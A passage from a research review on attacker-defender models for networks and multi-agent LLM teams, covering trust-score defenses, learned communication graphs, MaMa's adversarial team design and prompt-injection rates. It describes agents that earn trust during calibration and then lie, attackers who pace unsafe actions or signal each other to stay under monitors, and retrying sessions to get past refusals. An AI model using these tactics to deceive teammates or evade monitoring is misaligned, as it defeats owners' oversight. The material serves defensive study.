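To see how large the error is in less contrived networks, Ling and colleagues generated random ones with three, five or eight chains. Each chain had three controls that got harder after every failure and locked the attacker out after four. The greedy attacker in these tests weighed each control's chance of success against its delay. The researchers planned one set of delays for this attacker and another for the best attacker, and averaged the results over five networks for each combination of settings. These are the attacker's rewards with eight chains:

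| Discount rate | Planned for greedy attacker, meets greedy attacker | Planned for greedy attacker, meets best attacker | Planned for best attacker, meets best attacker | Misevaluation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The misevaluation ratio is the reward the defender expects the attacker to get, divided by the reward the best attacker actually gets. A ratio of 1 means the test was accurate. Across the 15 combinations of chains and discount rates, the ratio ranged from 0.23 to 0.69. In the worst case, with eight chains and a discount rate of 2, the defender expects to lose 0.16 but loses 0.70. The right delays would have limited the loss to 0.39.

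The evaluation gap in that case is 0.54. It is smaller at both ends of the table, where detection is either so slow that even a greedy attacker usually succeeds or so fast that even the best attacker usually fails.

Adding chains also widened the gap between the loss the defender expected and the actual loss. At a discount rate of 2, going from three chains to eight raised the loss the defender expected from 0.14 to 0.16, while the actual loss rose from 0.23 to 0.70. The greedy attacker gained almost nothing from the extra routes, so a defender who tested only against that attacker would think that adding routes barely increased the loss.

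The greedy attacker also changes route. After a failed attempt, its chance of getting past that control falls, and another chain may look better. The gap therefore comes from how badly it adapts. Testers who call their attacker adaptive because it changes course after failures haven't shown that their result is close to the worst case.

Part of the extra loss comes from the method used to plan for the greedy attacker, which isn't guaranteed to find the best delays. In the bottom row of the table, the greedy attacker got 0.08 against delays planned for it. The other set would have held any attacker, including the greedy one, to at most 0.06. This affects the comparison between the two sets of delays, but not the misevaluation ratio, which compares two attackers against the same delays.

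Ling and colleagues assume that the defender knows how likely each control is to fail, which they consider one of the hardest things to estimate in cybersecurity. Small errors in these probabilities made little difference in their tests.

### Routes that share a step

Separate chains model many networks poorly because routes often share steps. *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, Chin and Ling, 2026) extends the method to routes that branch and rejoin.

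In one of their examples, the attacker can choose between two controls that always give way. The slow one takes 2.5 units of time. The other takes one unit and leads to 20 more controls, each of which allows one quick attempt with a 10% chance of success. Any one success completes the attack. If an analyst draws this as 20 separate routes, the attacker has to get through the shared first control again for each one. The slow control then looks like the attacker's best choice, with a reward of 0.08. In the real network, the attacker passes the shared control once and can then try all 20, which raises the reward to 0.18.

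Agent teams often have this shape. In the bill-paying team, for example, every route starts with the web reader, so an attacker who gets an instruction past that agent can try several others behind it.

An index still gives the attacker's best plan in these networks if they are made of parts joined end to end or side by side. Tan and colleagues computed the plan in under 15 seconds for networks on which a standard solver gave up after 15 minutes. Finding the best plan becomes NP-hard if the attacker sometimes has to complete several parallel parts instead of one. They also note that the warning about planning for simple attackers still applies here, since separate chains are a special case of their networks.

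### Learning a way around blocked techniques

In *The Illusion of Optimal Defense* (2026), Shin, Zhai and colleagues studied an attacker who learns from one attack to the next. They built their network from 1,031 reports on 170 hacking groups and 50 campaigns. Its 1,110 points are entries in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, and its 6,653 links are steps the reports describe from one method to another. A ransomware attack starts at one of 12 entry points, such as a phishing email or a stolen account, and succeeds when it reaches the point where the attacker encrypts the victim's data.

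The defender blocks a fixed set of methods. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers calculated that at least 25 methods must be blocked to cut every route from the entry points to the goal. For budgets of 5, 10, 15 and 20, they chose sets that disconnect as many entry points as possible and lengthen the remaining routes. This is interdiction, with methods removed instead of edges. The best set can change a great deal as the budget grows. Only three of the methods in the 20-method set are also in the 25-method set, so a defender who had blocked 20 and could then block five more would have to replace most of the existing protection.

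Shin and colleagues compared two attackers, each over 1,000 attacks:

- **The random attacker** starts at a random entry point and chooses each next step at random, favoring steps that are common in the reports. If a step is blocked, the attacker can retry it up to ten times, then tries other steps and backs up if none is left. Each new attack starts with no memory of earlier ones.
- **The learning attacker** follows the same rules on retries and backing up, but uses Q-learning to keep a score for each step and carries the scores from one attack to the next. Reaching the goal earns 1,000 points, hitting a blocked method costs 50, and every other step costs 0.1. This attacker also learns which entry point to use, but can't switch to another once an attack has begun.

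The learning attacker succeeded more often than the random attacker at every budget below 25, so a defender who tested the 20-method set against the random attacker alone would have overestimated its protection. At a budget of 25, neither attacker ever succeeded. Against the larger incomplete sets, the learning attacker's successful attacks averaged only 15 to 25 attempted steps, and its routes got shorter with practice.

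The result at 25 was certain in advance because the set leaves no route open and blocked methods never work in this simulation. Neither condition is likely to hold exactly in practice. The network contains only steps that someone has reported, so a new method could open another route. If a block failed once in every 100 attempts, an attacker who retried it ten times would get through nearly 10% of the time.

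The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning. The learning attacker can choose where to start, which is a large advantage when some entry points lead nowhere. When it explores, it also picks steps without favoring the common ones, which may be the ones the defender is most likely to block. Comparing the learning attacker's early and late attacks isolates learning better. When the defender blocked any methods, the attacker's success rate generally started low and rose during training, so learning accounts for part of the difference.

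The total also includes the attacks made during training. The learning attacker at first chose every step at random. The share of random steps fell by 0.1% after each attack, so it was still about 37% after 1,000 attacks, far above the planned minimum of 5%. A fully trained attacker would probably do better than these totals suggest.

Other features of the simulation make the attacker look more dangerous. The same methods stay blocked for all 1,000 attacks. A real company would change its defenses after suffering even a few ransomware attacks. Fixed defenses are a more reasonable assumption if the attacks hit many companies that bought the same protection, and Shin and colleagues mention that hacking groups share what they learn.

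The attacker also loses little by failing. Hitting a blocked method lowers its score but never ends the attack or alerts anyone, and an attack can last up to 10,000 steps. If each blocked attempt gave the defender a 10% chance of noticing and removing the intruder, the attacker would have only a 12% chance of still being in the network after 20 blocked attempts. That would make learning by trial and error much harder. Shin and colleagues plan to study how often a defender should change the blocked methods to disrupt the learning.

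### When planning for the worst does harm

Testing against weak attackers can be misleading, but Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024) argue in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* that assuming the attacker knows everything, which might seem safest, also has drawbacks.

They simulated ransomware spreading through networks of 50 computers. The attacker wins by controlling more than 80% of the computers, and the defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out for 500 turns. The defender can scan for infections, make computers harder to infect, or restore a computer to a clean state. Restoring is the most expensive action. The defender gets false alarms, so some of the computers it restores were never infected.

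The attacker and the defender were both learning programs. The researchers trained an "optimistic" defender against an attacker that could see only the computers it controlled and their neighbors, and a "pessimistic" defender against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. They then ran each defender through 500 games against each kind of attacker.

The optimistic defender did better on average. The pessimistic one used 42% of its actions to restore computers, compared with 33% for the optimistic one, and spent less effort on prevention. Galinkin and colleagues conclude that it had learned to overreact to false alarms and to limit its losses instead of trying to win. Every simulated network had an attacker in it, but most real networks have none most of the time, so restoring computers this often would be even more wasteful in ordinary use.

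This is good evidence that training against an all-knowing attacker can produce a bad defender, but much weaker evidence against planning for the worst case. Training the pessimistic defender for longer made it worse, which suggests that the learning method settled on a poor strategy. An exact worst-case plan can't have this problem, because by definition no other plan does better in the worst case.

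The evaluation was also static. Galinkin and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against either finished defender, so nobody knows how much an attacker trained against the optimistic defender could gain. They did test both defenders against an attacker that follows fixed rules, which neither had faced in training. Both did well, and the researchers take this as a sign that training against attackers who learn prepares a defender better than training against fixed ones.

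An exact worst-case plan can still lose more than necessary when the attacker is weak. In the original bill-paying team, if every attacker picks a route by tossing a coin, the fixed cut loses 30% on average, compared with 36% for the random plan. If a share q of attackers know the plan instead, the fixed cut's average loss rises to 30 + 30q percent. The fixed cut is therefore better only if q is below 0.2, meaning that more than 80% of attackers toss a coin.

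Ling and colleagues' results allow a similar estimate. With eight chains and a discount rate of 2, a defender who plans delays for the best attacker loses at most 0.39 to any attacker. A defender who plans for a greedy attacker loses 0.16 to that attacker, so planning for the best attacker adds at most 0.23 to the loss when the attacker is greedy. It reduces the loss by 0.31 when the attacker is the best one. Planning for the best attacker is therefore the better choice if at least 43% of attackers are that good. The threshold may be much lower, since the greedy attacker may get well under 0.39.

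The owner also has to decide whether the worst case includes attackers who can see the result of the random draw, or only attackers who respond to the defense. In the three-route team, an owner who assumes that attackers always see the draw would give up randomizing and accept a 60% loss. If the draw is easy to hide, the random cut would have held the loss to 41%, which is 19 points lower.

### Persistence is getting cheaper

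Trying many routes used to take skilled people a lot of time. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which describes attacks by people using AI agents. The NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in such attacks since September (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones, and can try all of a target's internet-facing systems in quick succession.

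Johnson also quotes Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, on how attackers get past model safeguards. If a model refuses, they can start a new session and try again, which works well enough for many groups. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organization in Argentina and gave an agent only rudimentary instructions. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

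These reports show that attackers have become more persistent, but not that they choose routes well. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC said none of the weaknesses were new and the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. An attacker who tries everything in quick succession is closer to Shin and colleagues' random attacker than to one following the Gittins index. But when each attempt takes few resources, attackers can also learn which routes work by trying them, and an attacker with enough attempts may not need to choose well.

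In Ling and colleagues' model, the attacker's reward depends only on the discount rate multiplied by the time taken. An attacker who works four times as fast therefore gains as much as if the discount rate had fallen from 2 to 0.5. With eight chains and the best possible delays, this speedup raises the attacker's reward from 0.39 to 0.72. But the NCSC points out that fast, large-scale attacks are noisy and give defenders plenty to track, and an attacker who is easier to detect faces a higher discount rate, which lowers the reward.

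Speed helps an attacker only where the delay comes from the attacker's own work. A login system that makes everyone wait a minute after a wrong password slows a program as much as a person. Language-model agents don't have this protection by default. An agent that starts each task with no memory of the last will read the twentieth version of a hostile message as if it were the first, so it doesn't become more likely to resist after a failed attack. For a control that becomes stricter after failed attempts, the owner of the bill-paying team would need ordinary software outside the agents to count rejected payment requests and delay new ones after several rejections.

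## Trust weights that change during the task

Language-model agents don't remember who misled them last time, but their owner can keep a record and tell them how far to trust each teammate. This weakens an edge in the network without cutting it. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) tested three defenses of this kind. With GPT-5 mini, one of them cut attack success from 19% to 2% when the attacker always lied, but attack success rose to 83% when the attacker earned trust before lying.

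### How beliefs spread through a team

The defenses build on a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 to describe how people in a group change their opinions. Each agent i has a belief bᵢ(t) after round t, such as the probability it gives to each possible answer. In the next round, the belief becomes

bᵢ(t+1) = γᵢsᵢ + (1 − γᵢ)αᵢbᵢ(t) + (1 − γᵢ)(1 − αᵢ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼbⱼ(t)

The first term is the pull of the agent's original belief sᵢ, weighted by its stubbornness γ. The second is its present belief, and α measures how slowly the agent moves away from it. The third is the average belief of its neighbors, weighted by influence wᵢⱼ, which is the share of agent i's attention to its neighbors that goes to agent j. The shares for each agent add up to 1.

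Suppose the bill-paying team sends all its messages through a planner that an attacker controls. The reviewer starts 10% sure that a supplier's new bank details are genuine, while the planner reports 100% certainty in every round. If the reviewer puts 20% of its weight on its original belief, 60% on its present one and 20% on the planner's (γ = 0.2, α = 0.75), its belief rises to 28% after one round, 45% after three and 52% after five. A test that stopped after three rounds would miss the rise above 50% and record a failed attack.

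The reviewer's belief eventually settles at 55%, halfway between its own starting point and the planner's. In general, the share of an agent's final belief that comes from its neighbors is

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / (1 − (1 − γ)α)

which is one half in this example. If the reviewer had no stubbornness at all, ψ would be 1 and the planner would eventually convince it completely, however slowly it changed its mind. The same holds for a whole connected team. One agent that never moves will win over all the others if none of them holds on to its original belief.

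### How well the model fits

Abedini and colleagues ran teams on six language models, with one attacker per team. The agents discussed 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 on common sense and 100 on which software tool suits a request. The attacker was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own opinion. After each of ten rounds, every agent reported a probability for each option. The researchers later fitted the equation to these probabilities, and the agents never saw it.

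The equation fitted closely, with an average R² between 0.85 and 0.98 depending on the model and the type of question (1 is a perfect fit). When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, it predicted the last three with an R² between 0.77 and 0.97. This prediction is fairly easy because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds. In one example, the attacker argued that a tool named "SMS_v2" was a decoy and that the right tool for sending a text message was "petFood". The hub accepted this in the next round and all the other agents accepted it one round later, so there were no later changes to predict.

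The model implies that agents who listen more to their neighbors are easier to mislead. This was usually true, but when every agent read every other agent's messages, GPT-5 mini agents told to be highly agreeable were misled less often than moderately agreeable ones. On the tool questions, among agents that argued weakly for their own views, the rates were 2% for highly agreeable agents and 28% for moderately agreeable ones. The highly agreeable agents may have been listening to their four honest teammates, whose arguments were better than the attacker's. The equation's trust weights are fixed, so it can't represent an agent that pays more attention to good arguments.

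### Where the attacker sits

The attack success rate here is the share of honest agents who start with the right answer and end with a wrong one. It is measured only on questions that the whole team gets right without an attacker. The table compares the measured rates in teams of six with the model's prediction of the attacker's share of the team's average final belief. The predictions assume that ψ is one half and that agents pay equal attention to all their neighbors.

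| Attacker's position | Attacker's share of the average belief (predicted) | Attack success (measured) |
|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 58% | 65% |
| Complete network | 31% | 33% |
| Outer agent, or leaf, of a star | 23% | 24% |

The two columns measure different things, so the close match in size is partly luck. The comparison tests the predicted order, which Abedini and colleagues prove for any team of three or more when ψ is the same for every honest agent. The measured rates are averages over six models, both question types and four sets of instructions for the honest agents.

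A hub attacker is strong because the outer agents receive messages from nobody else. In the other two positions, honest messages compete with the attacker's, so adding honest agents dilutes the attack. With equal attention, the attacker's predicted share in those positions shrinks toward zero as the team grows, while a hub attacker's share never falls below ψ. In the experiments, going from four agents to eight generally lowered attack success, but helped least against a hub attacker.

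### Pruning by degrees

Setting wᵢⱼ to zero has the same effect in the model as cutting the edge from agent j to agent i. Setting it to zero for every listener quarantines agent j, as G-Safeguard does with agents it flags. Values between zero and one only weaken the edge, so the owner can act on a slight suspicion without losing everything the agent contributes.

In practice, the owner can't directly set how much attention a language model pays to each message. Abedini and colleagues attached a trust score to each message and instructed the recipients to rank their teammates by score and follow the highest-ranked ones, even when the majority disagreed. The recipient still reads every message, so a persuasive one can sway the recipient despite a low score. Vaid's agents, for instance, often copied code that a reviewer had labeled as rejected.

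The scores depend on the answer each agent gives before it hears from the others. The three defenses differ in when they update them:

- **Frozen trust.** The agents answer ten calibration questions. An agent's score is the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets eight right has 0.8² = 0.64. The scores then stay fixed.
- **Random updates.** Every agent starts at 0.5. The owner checks a random 20% of the real questions and adjusts the scores after each check.
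- **Both.** The scores start from the calibration questions and then change through random checks.

In the defenses with random checks, each check changes an agent's score W in two steps:

m ← 0.8m + 0.2(c − W)

W ← W + 0.4m

Here c is 1 if the agent's answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and m is a running average that keeps a single mistake from changing the score much. W stays between 0 and 1.

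Ten questions give only a rough estimate of an honest agent's ability. An agent that answers correctly 80% of the time has about a one in eight chance of getting six or fewer right, which would leave it with a score of 0.36 or less for the rest of the run.

### Static and adaptive results

The static attacker lies throughout, including during calibration. The adaptive attacker answers the calibration questions correctly and starts lying afterwards. These attack success rates are averages over the three positions and both types of question:

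| Model | No defense | Random updates, static attacker | Frozen trust, static attacker | Frozen trust, adaptive attacker | Both, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

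In the static tests, frozen trust was the best defense or tied for best with every model. Its evaluation gap was at least 41 points with MiniMax M2.5 and 93 points with GPT-OSS-120B. The adaptive attacker did better against frozen trust than against a team with no defense, because frozen trust gave the attacker authority. With GPT-5 mini, frozen trust is better than no defense only if fewer than about 21% of attackers behave well during calibration. This threshold ranges from 8% with GPT-OSS-120B to 49% with Ministral.

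The instruction to follow the highest-ranked agents probably made this worse. After calibration, the attacker has a score of 1, while an honest agent with 80% accuracy has 0.64. If agents in a complete network of six divided their attention in proportion to the scores, the attacker would get 28% of each honest agent's attention instead of 20%. With ψ at one half, this would raise the attacker's share of the average belief only from 31% to 35%. But if agents follow whoever ranks highest, the same small lead gives the attacker nearly complete control.

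Adding random checks after calibration brought the rates for Ministral and Qwen3 back below their levels with no defense. The other three models recovered only partly and still did worse against this attacker than they would have without trust scores.

Some of the remaining loss occurs because lowering a score takes time. Under the update rule, an attacker with a score of 1 falls to 0.92 after one checked lie, 0.61 after three and zero after seven. With one question in five checked, three checks take 15 questions on average. If the attack worked at the frozen-trust rate for the first 15 of 100 questions and at the static rate after that, the average would be about 12% with Qwen3 and 16% with GPT-OSS-120B, close to the measured 8% and 15%. With GPT-5 mini it would be 14%, far below the measured 35%, so the attacker evidently kept its influence for longer in those teams.

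With MiniMax M2.5, random updates raised attack success from 10% to 16% even against the static attacker, although the paper's text describes a consistent decrease across models. One possible reason for the increase is that all the scores start at 0.5, so they carry no information at first, while the instructions already tell agents not to rely on the majority, which is honest in these teams.

Trust scores also reduced attack success where the model predicts they shouldn't, with the attacker at the hub of a star. An outer agent has only one neighbor, so in the model it gives the hub all of its attention whatever the hub's trust score. Yet the 2% average for GPT-5 mini with frozen trust includes the hub position, so attack success there must have been below 10%, compared with about 39% without a defense. The low score probably made the outer agents rely more on their own first answers, which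 the model would represent as a change in stubbornness or α rather than in w.

### What the attacker has to know

Abedini and colleagues call their adaptive attacker a worst case because it knows which questions are for calibration, which a real network wouldn't reveal. But if calibration always comes first, an attacker doesn't need to know exactly which questions those are. It can behave well for the first few dozen questions, which only delays its attack.

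Defenses with random checks could face worse attackers than this one, which lies on every question after calibration, the easiest behavior for those checks to catch. An attacker who lies on one question in ten will keep an average score of about 0.9, higher than an honest agent who is right 80% of the time. An attacker who wants a single fraudulent payment can answer every other question honestly. The owner has a one in five chance of checking the payment question, and even then the score falls only to 0.92, after the money has gone. Abedini and colleagues leave attackers who target only specific decisions to future work. They report results for random updates alone only against the static attacker, so the 2% for GPT-5 mini is weak evidence of how that defense would perform against other attackers.

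Attackers could also exploit the scores. Agents can't see their own scores, but they can see their neighbors', so two attackers on the same team could tell each other when it was safe to lie.

Penalizing bad behavior more heavily makes it harder for an agent to lie occasionally and stay trusted. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) computes trust as a/(a + b), where a grows with each safe action and b grows much faster with each unsafe one. It isolates any agent whose trust falls below 0.3 and replaces it with a clean copy. In tests on teams that write code, DynaTrust blocked 92.4% of malicious actions and left task success almost unchanged, at 84.9% compared with 85.4% for an undefended team. Isolating an agent after its first failed check blocked slightly more, 94.8%, but cut task success to 66.5%.

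This tolerance of occasional mistakes also helps a patient attacker. In a 100-turn example, the malicious agent attacked as early as turn 7 but stayed in the network until turn 69. Its attacks came at preset triggers, but an attacker who knew the rule could space them out. If an unsafe action counted ten times as much as a safe one, for instance, an agent that took five safe actions for every unsafe one would settle at a trust of 5/(5 + 10) = 0.33 and never be isolated. DynaTrust also screens individual instructions, so the attacker would still have to get each malicious instruction past that check.

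### What the owner has to know

All three of Abedini and colleagues' defenses need questions with known answers. For the bill-paying team, the owner could use old invoices for calibration. The random checks are more demanding because they apply to real work, so someone would have to independently verify one payment in five. For tasks like writing a business plan, there may be no right answer to check against.

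The calibration questions also have to test the ability that matters. Xia and Wang (2026), in *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?*, study a system that sends each task to the agent with the best record in the skill it requires. Records in any one skill are thin, so the system also counts results in related skills at a reduced weight β. An agent's trust for the target skill is then

(βBf + nr) / (βB + n)

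where f is its average score over B tasks in the related skill, and r is its average score over n tasks in the target skill. If the agent has never tried the target skill, n is zero and everything cancels except f. A single perfect result in an easy skill therefore earns full trust in a harder one, however small β is.

Xia and Wang added such an attacker to the published records of 14 agents. It had a perfect record in note-taking and no ability at phone tasks, but it was chosen for the phone tasks over every honest agent. The gap in competence between the chosen agent and the best available one rose from 0 to 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1. Capping the evidence borrowed from other skills didn't help. Ignoring that evidence for agents with no direct record in the target skill reduced the gap to zero, although attackers can get around this rule with more effort. In the bill-paying team, an agent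 could likewise earn trust by copying invoice dates correctly, then use that trust to vouch for false bank details.

Some defenses based on trust have a smaller evaluation gap. *ATrust* (2026) protects a single agent by controlling which outside sources it trusts. On an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, the original attacks succeeded 3.61% of the time with the defense and 50.19% without it. An automated search for better wording raised the rate with the defense to 8.26%, and a handwritten attack claiming that the sources were trustworthy raised it to 12.11%. The gap is therefore at least 8.5 percentage points, and it could be larger because only two attempts at evasion were tested. A defense that only keeps text out can also do less harm when it fails, because an attacker who gets past it has roughly the influence they would have had without it, whereas a trust score can give an attacker more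 influence than they started with.

### Learning which edges to use

Before the team starts work, an owner can use known answers to train a program that chooses the edges, instead of using them to score agents during the task. In *TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026), a neural network reads what each agent and its neighbors wrote in earlier rounds and gives the agent a score between 0 and 1. TodyComm drops the agents with the lowest scores. It then ranks the possible edges by the product of the two agents' scores and adds them in that order, skipping any that would create a loop or exceed a limit on connections. After the last round, it scores the agents again and weights their votes by those scores. Training rewards choices that lead to a correct final answer, so nobody has to label the attackers.

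Fan and colleagues tested teams of six over four rounds, in which two, three or four agents turned hostile in round three or four. On MMLU exam questions with four hostile agents, accuracy was 64.7% with TodyComm and 53.4% with AgentPrune, which learns its edges in advance. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, TodyComm reached 80.5%, compared with 41.0% for the best alternative. BlindGuard's scoring rule would have trouble when most agents are hostile because it treats the majority as normal. TodyComm can favor a minority because it learned in training which kinds of messages lead to right answers. But on medical questions with two hostile agents, it reached only 61.0%, while a rival that, like AgentPrune, fixes its network in advance reached 67.0%.

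These attackers behave well at first and then turn hostile, like the one that defeated frozen trust, but their timing and prompts don't depend on TodyComm's scores. TodyComm usually held up when the attack changed between training and testing, but some changes lowered its accuracy. With four hostile agents running on Qwen3-8B, its accuracy on MMLU was 60.1% when it had trained on the same attack, in which agents argued for a specific wrong answer, and 49.7% when it had trained on agents that could choose any wrong answer. When the subject, the type of attack, its timing and the share of attackers all changed at once, accuracy fell as low as 45.1%. All of these tests are static. An adaptive attacker would search for misleading messages that TodyComm scores highly, and could wait to turn hostile until its score was high enough to reach the most teammates. TodyComm chooses each round's edges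 from the previous round's messages, so the first hostile message would get through, as it does with G-Safeguard.

*Active Learning for Communication Structure Optimization in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the network before deployment. Each possible edge has a probability of being open, and training raises the probabilities that lead to right answers. The paper's main finding is that the choice of training questions matters a great deal. To choose them, the method runs several versions of the network on each candidate question. A question that every version gets right, or every version gets wrong, provides no information about which edges to keep. Likewise, ten calibration questions that all the agents can answer would give each agent the same score.

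In teams of six with three agents instructed to mislead the others, average accuracy on MMLU was 75.7% with no training, 76.9% with training on randomly chosen questions and 78.3% with training on selected ones. In the worst quarter of runs, the averages were 73.4%, 72.0% and 76.3%, so training on selected questions had a larger advantage and training on random ones was slightly worse than no training.

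Here too, the attackers followed fixed instructions. Learning the network in advance has the same weakness as frozen trust, because an agent that gives good answers during training gets open edges and keeps them even if it later turns hostile. Retraining periodically would eventually close those edges, but only if the agent misbehaves on questions whose answers the owner knows.

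## Designing an agent team against its strongest attacker

TodyComm and similar programs learn which edges to use while facing attackers whose instructions never change. *MaMa* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2026) lets the attacker respond to each new design. One language model designs a team of agents, another looks for the most harmful way to take over one of them, and the first then revises the design. The finished teams were much safer in tests, but the search for attacks was short and probably missed some of the worst ones. Other researchers reduce the attacker's options by limiting in advance what a message or an agent can do.

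### A designer and an adversary

MaMa describes a team as (A, T, G), where A is the set of agents, T is the set of tools, and G is the communication graph. Each agent has its own instructions and list of tools. The designer is the leader and commits to all three. The adversary, as the follower, chooses ε agents and rewrites their instructions, but it can't alter the tools or the graph.

The designer solves

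max over x of [ E q(x) + η · E s(x, y\*) ]

where x is the design, q is the quality of its work when nobody attacks, s is its safety under attack, and y\* is the attack that makes s as low as possible. The weight η sets how much safety counts compared with quality. Nöther and colleagues set both η and ε to 1 in most of their tests. The game isn't zero-sum, because the adversary ignores quality. An attacker who only wants to stop the team from working is therefore outside the threat model.

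MaMa searches for a good design in five steps:

1. It picks a starting design from an archive of earlier ones.
2. The designer, GPT-5.1, reads that design's scores and the five most harmful attacks on it, then makes one change, such as adding an agent or changing who speaks next.
3. MaMa runs the new team ten times without an attack and rates the quality of its work.
4. The adversary, Qwen3:32b, makes 25 attempts to attack the new team and learns from its best earlier attempts. MaMa runs each attack once and keeps the five with the lowest safety ratings.
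5. The design, its scores and the attacks go into the archive.

After 25 rounds, MaMa returns the design with the highest total of quality and safety. In step 1, it picks design i from an archive of n designs with probability

P(i) = 0.3/n + 0.7 · exp(3(rᵢ − r_max)) / Σⱼ exp(3(rⱼ − r_max))

where rᵢ is the design's total score and r_max is the highest total so far. If the archive held two designs with totals of 8 and 7, MaMa would start from the better one 82% of the time. The occasional choice of a weaker design keeps the search from getting stuck.

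Israeli and Wood's similar loop for choosing cuts ends with a guarantee, because a shortest-path calculation finds the attacker's exact best reply. MaMa has no such guarantee, because language models both design the team and look for the attacker's reply. MaMa's search is also slow, taking two to five days for each kind of task.

### Safer teams and how they work

Nöther and colleagues tested MaMa in six simulated environments and reported the most detail on four. A language model rated safety from 1 to 5, where 5 means at most very minor concerns and 1 means possible real-world harm. Its ratings agreed closely with human ratings on a sample of 50 runs. The safety scores under attack are averages over the five most harmful of 25 attacks.

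The last two columns come from a separate test, in which the adversary had to make a specific agent take a specific harmful action. A fixed rule determined whether each attack succeeded, and the attack success rate (ASR) is the share that did. The standard guardrails limit which tools the agents can use.

| Environment | Initial team, no attack | Initial team, attacked | MaMa's team, attacked | ASR, standard guardrails | ASR, MaMa |
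|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 56% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 39% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 9% | 5% |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 47% | 25% |

The initial teams already had the standard guardrails, but one compromised agent was enough to book trips to disaster areas or send large sums of money. MaMa's teams were safer in every environment, and the quality of their work was close to that of teams designed for quality alone.

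Many of the new designs require at least three agents for an action. One gives the instruction, another drafts the action, and a third approves it. In the bill-paying team, the planner could order a payment, the payment agent could prepare it, and the reviewer could release it. An attacker who controls only the planner would have to deceive the other two. The designs also have agents watch one another. When an approver let spam through, for instance, other agents noticed and sent an apology, which limited the harm but didn't prevent it.

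Nöther and colleagues argue that a team designed to survive a takeover should also resist weaker attackers. They tested this with instructions hidden in tool outputs. Compared with standard guardrails, their design cut the attack success rate from 21% to 0.7% in travel planning and from 46% to 24% in the personal assistant. In code generation the rate barely changed, from 10.3% to 9.7%, and marking outside text as data did better, at 7.9%. The 24% for the personal assistant is higher than the 15% for a targeted takeover. The two tests had different goals, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but a hostile tool output can reach every agent that uses the tool, whereas the takeover affected only one agent.

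The ban on altering tools and the graph matters most for designs that enforce approval through a tool. If the payment tool checks for the reviewer's approval, an attacker who can change that tool doesn't need to deceive anyone. An attacker could also add an edge that isn't in the graph, as the agents at OpenAI did when they set up a message board.

### When the attacker controls more agents

Requiring three agents in a chain to approve an action should help less as the attacker takes over more of them. Suppose each honest agent approves a harmful action 30% of the time, independently of the others. The attack then succeeds 9% of the time if one agent is compromised, 30% if two are, and always if all three are.

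Most of MaMa's teams stayed safe with up to three compromised agents. Safety often dropped steeply with four or more, when the attacker could control more than half the team. Three compromised agents should be enough to get an action through a three-agent chain, so either other agents intervened or the adversary didn't find the right three. A team of seven has 35 possible sets of three, so the adversary couldn't try them all in 25 attempts.

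An owner could design for more compromised agents from the start, but the quality of the work suffers. These are the scores when MaMa's adversary controlled one, two or three agents during the design process:

| Environment | Quality: one, two, three | Safety: one, two, three |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.1, 3.4, 3.6 | 3.8, 3.9, 4.0 |
| Personal assistant | 3.4, 3.2, 1.5 | 4.0, 4.6, 4.2 |
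| Financial articles | 3.8, 3.7, 3.5 | 4.3, 4.5, 4.0 |
| Code generation | 3.6, 3.0, 2.8 | 4.6, 4.0, 4.0 |

Nöther and colleagues conclude that designing for more adversaries makes teams safer, but the improvement was steady only in travel planning. The personal assistant designed for three adversaries was slightly safer than the one designed for one, but it did its work so much worse that its total score was 5.7, down from 7.4.

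### Why 25 attempts can't find the worst case

The true worst-case safety of a design is its lowest average safety over every possible attack. The adversary tries only 25, so the measured safety is an upper bound on the true worst case. Averaging the five strongest attacks, instead of reporting only the strongest, raises the score further. (The bound is approximate. MaMa runs each attack once, so some attacks may get low ratings by bad luck.)

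The bound could be far from the true value. In a separate comparison on travel planning, Nöther and colleagues tried six language models as the adversary. The safety score was 2.2 with Gemma3:27b, 2.4 with Qwen3:32b and 4.84 with Mistral-7b. A tester who had only Mistral would have concluded that attacks did almost no harm. There is no evidence that Gemma found the worst attack, and real attackers can use much stronger models.

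Some weaknesses also take many attempts to find. In the hijacking contest that CAISI described, attempts against the most robust model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded 0.5% of the time (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). At that rate, 25 independent attempts would all fail 88% of the time, and the model would look perfectly safe. People are also still better than automated search at finding attacks. On a selected set of defenses, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded in 69% of scenarios, while human testers together succeeded in all of them.

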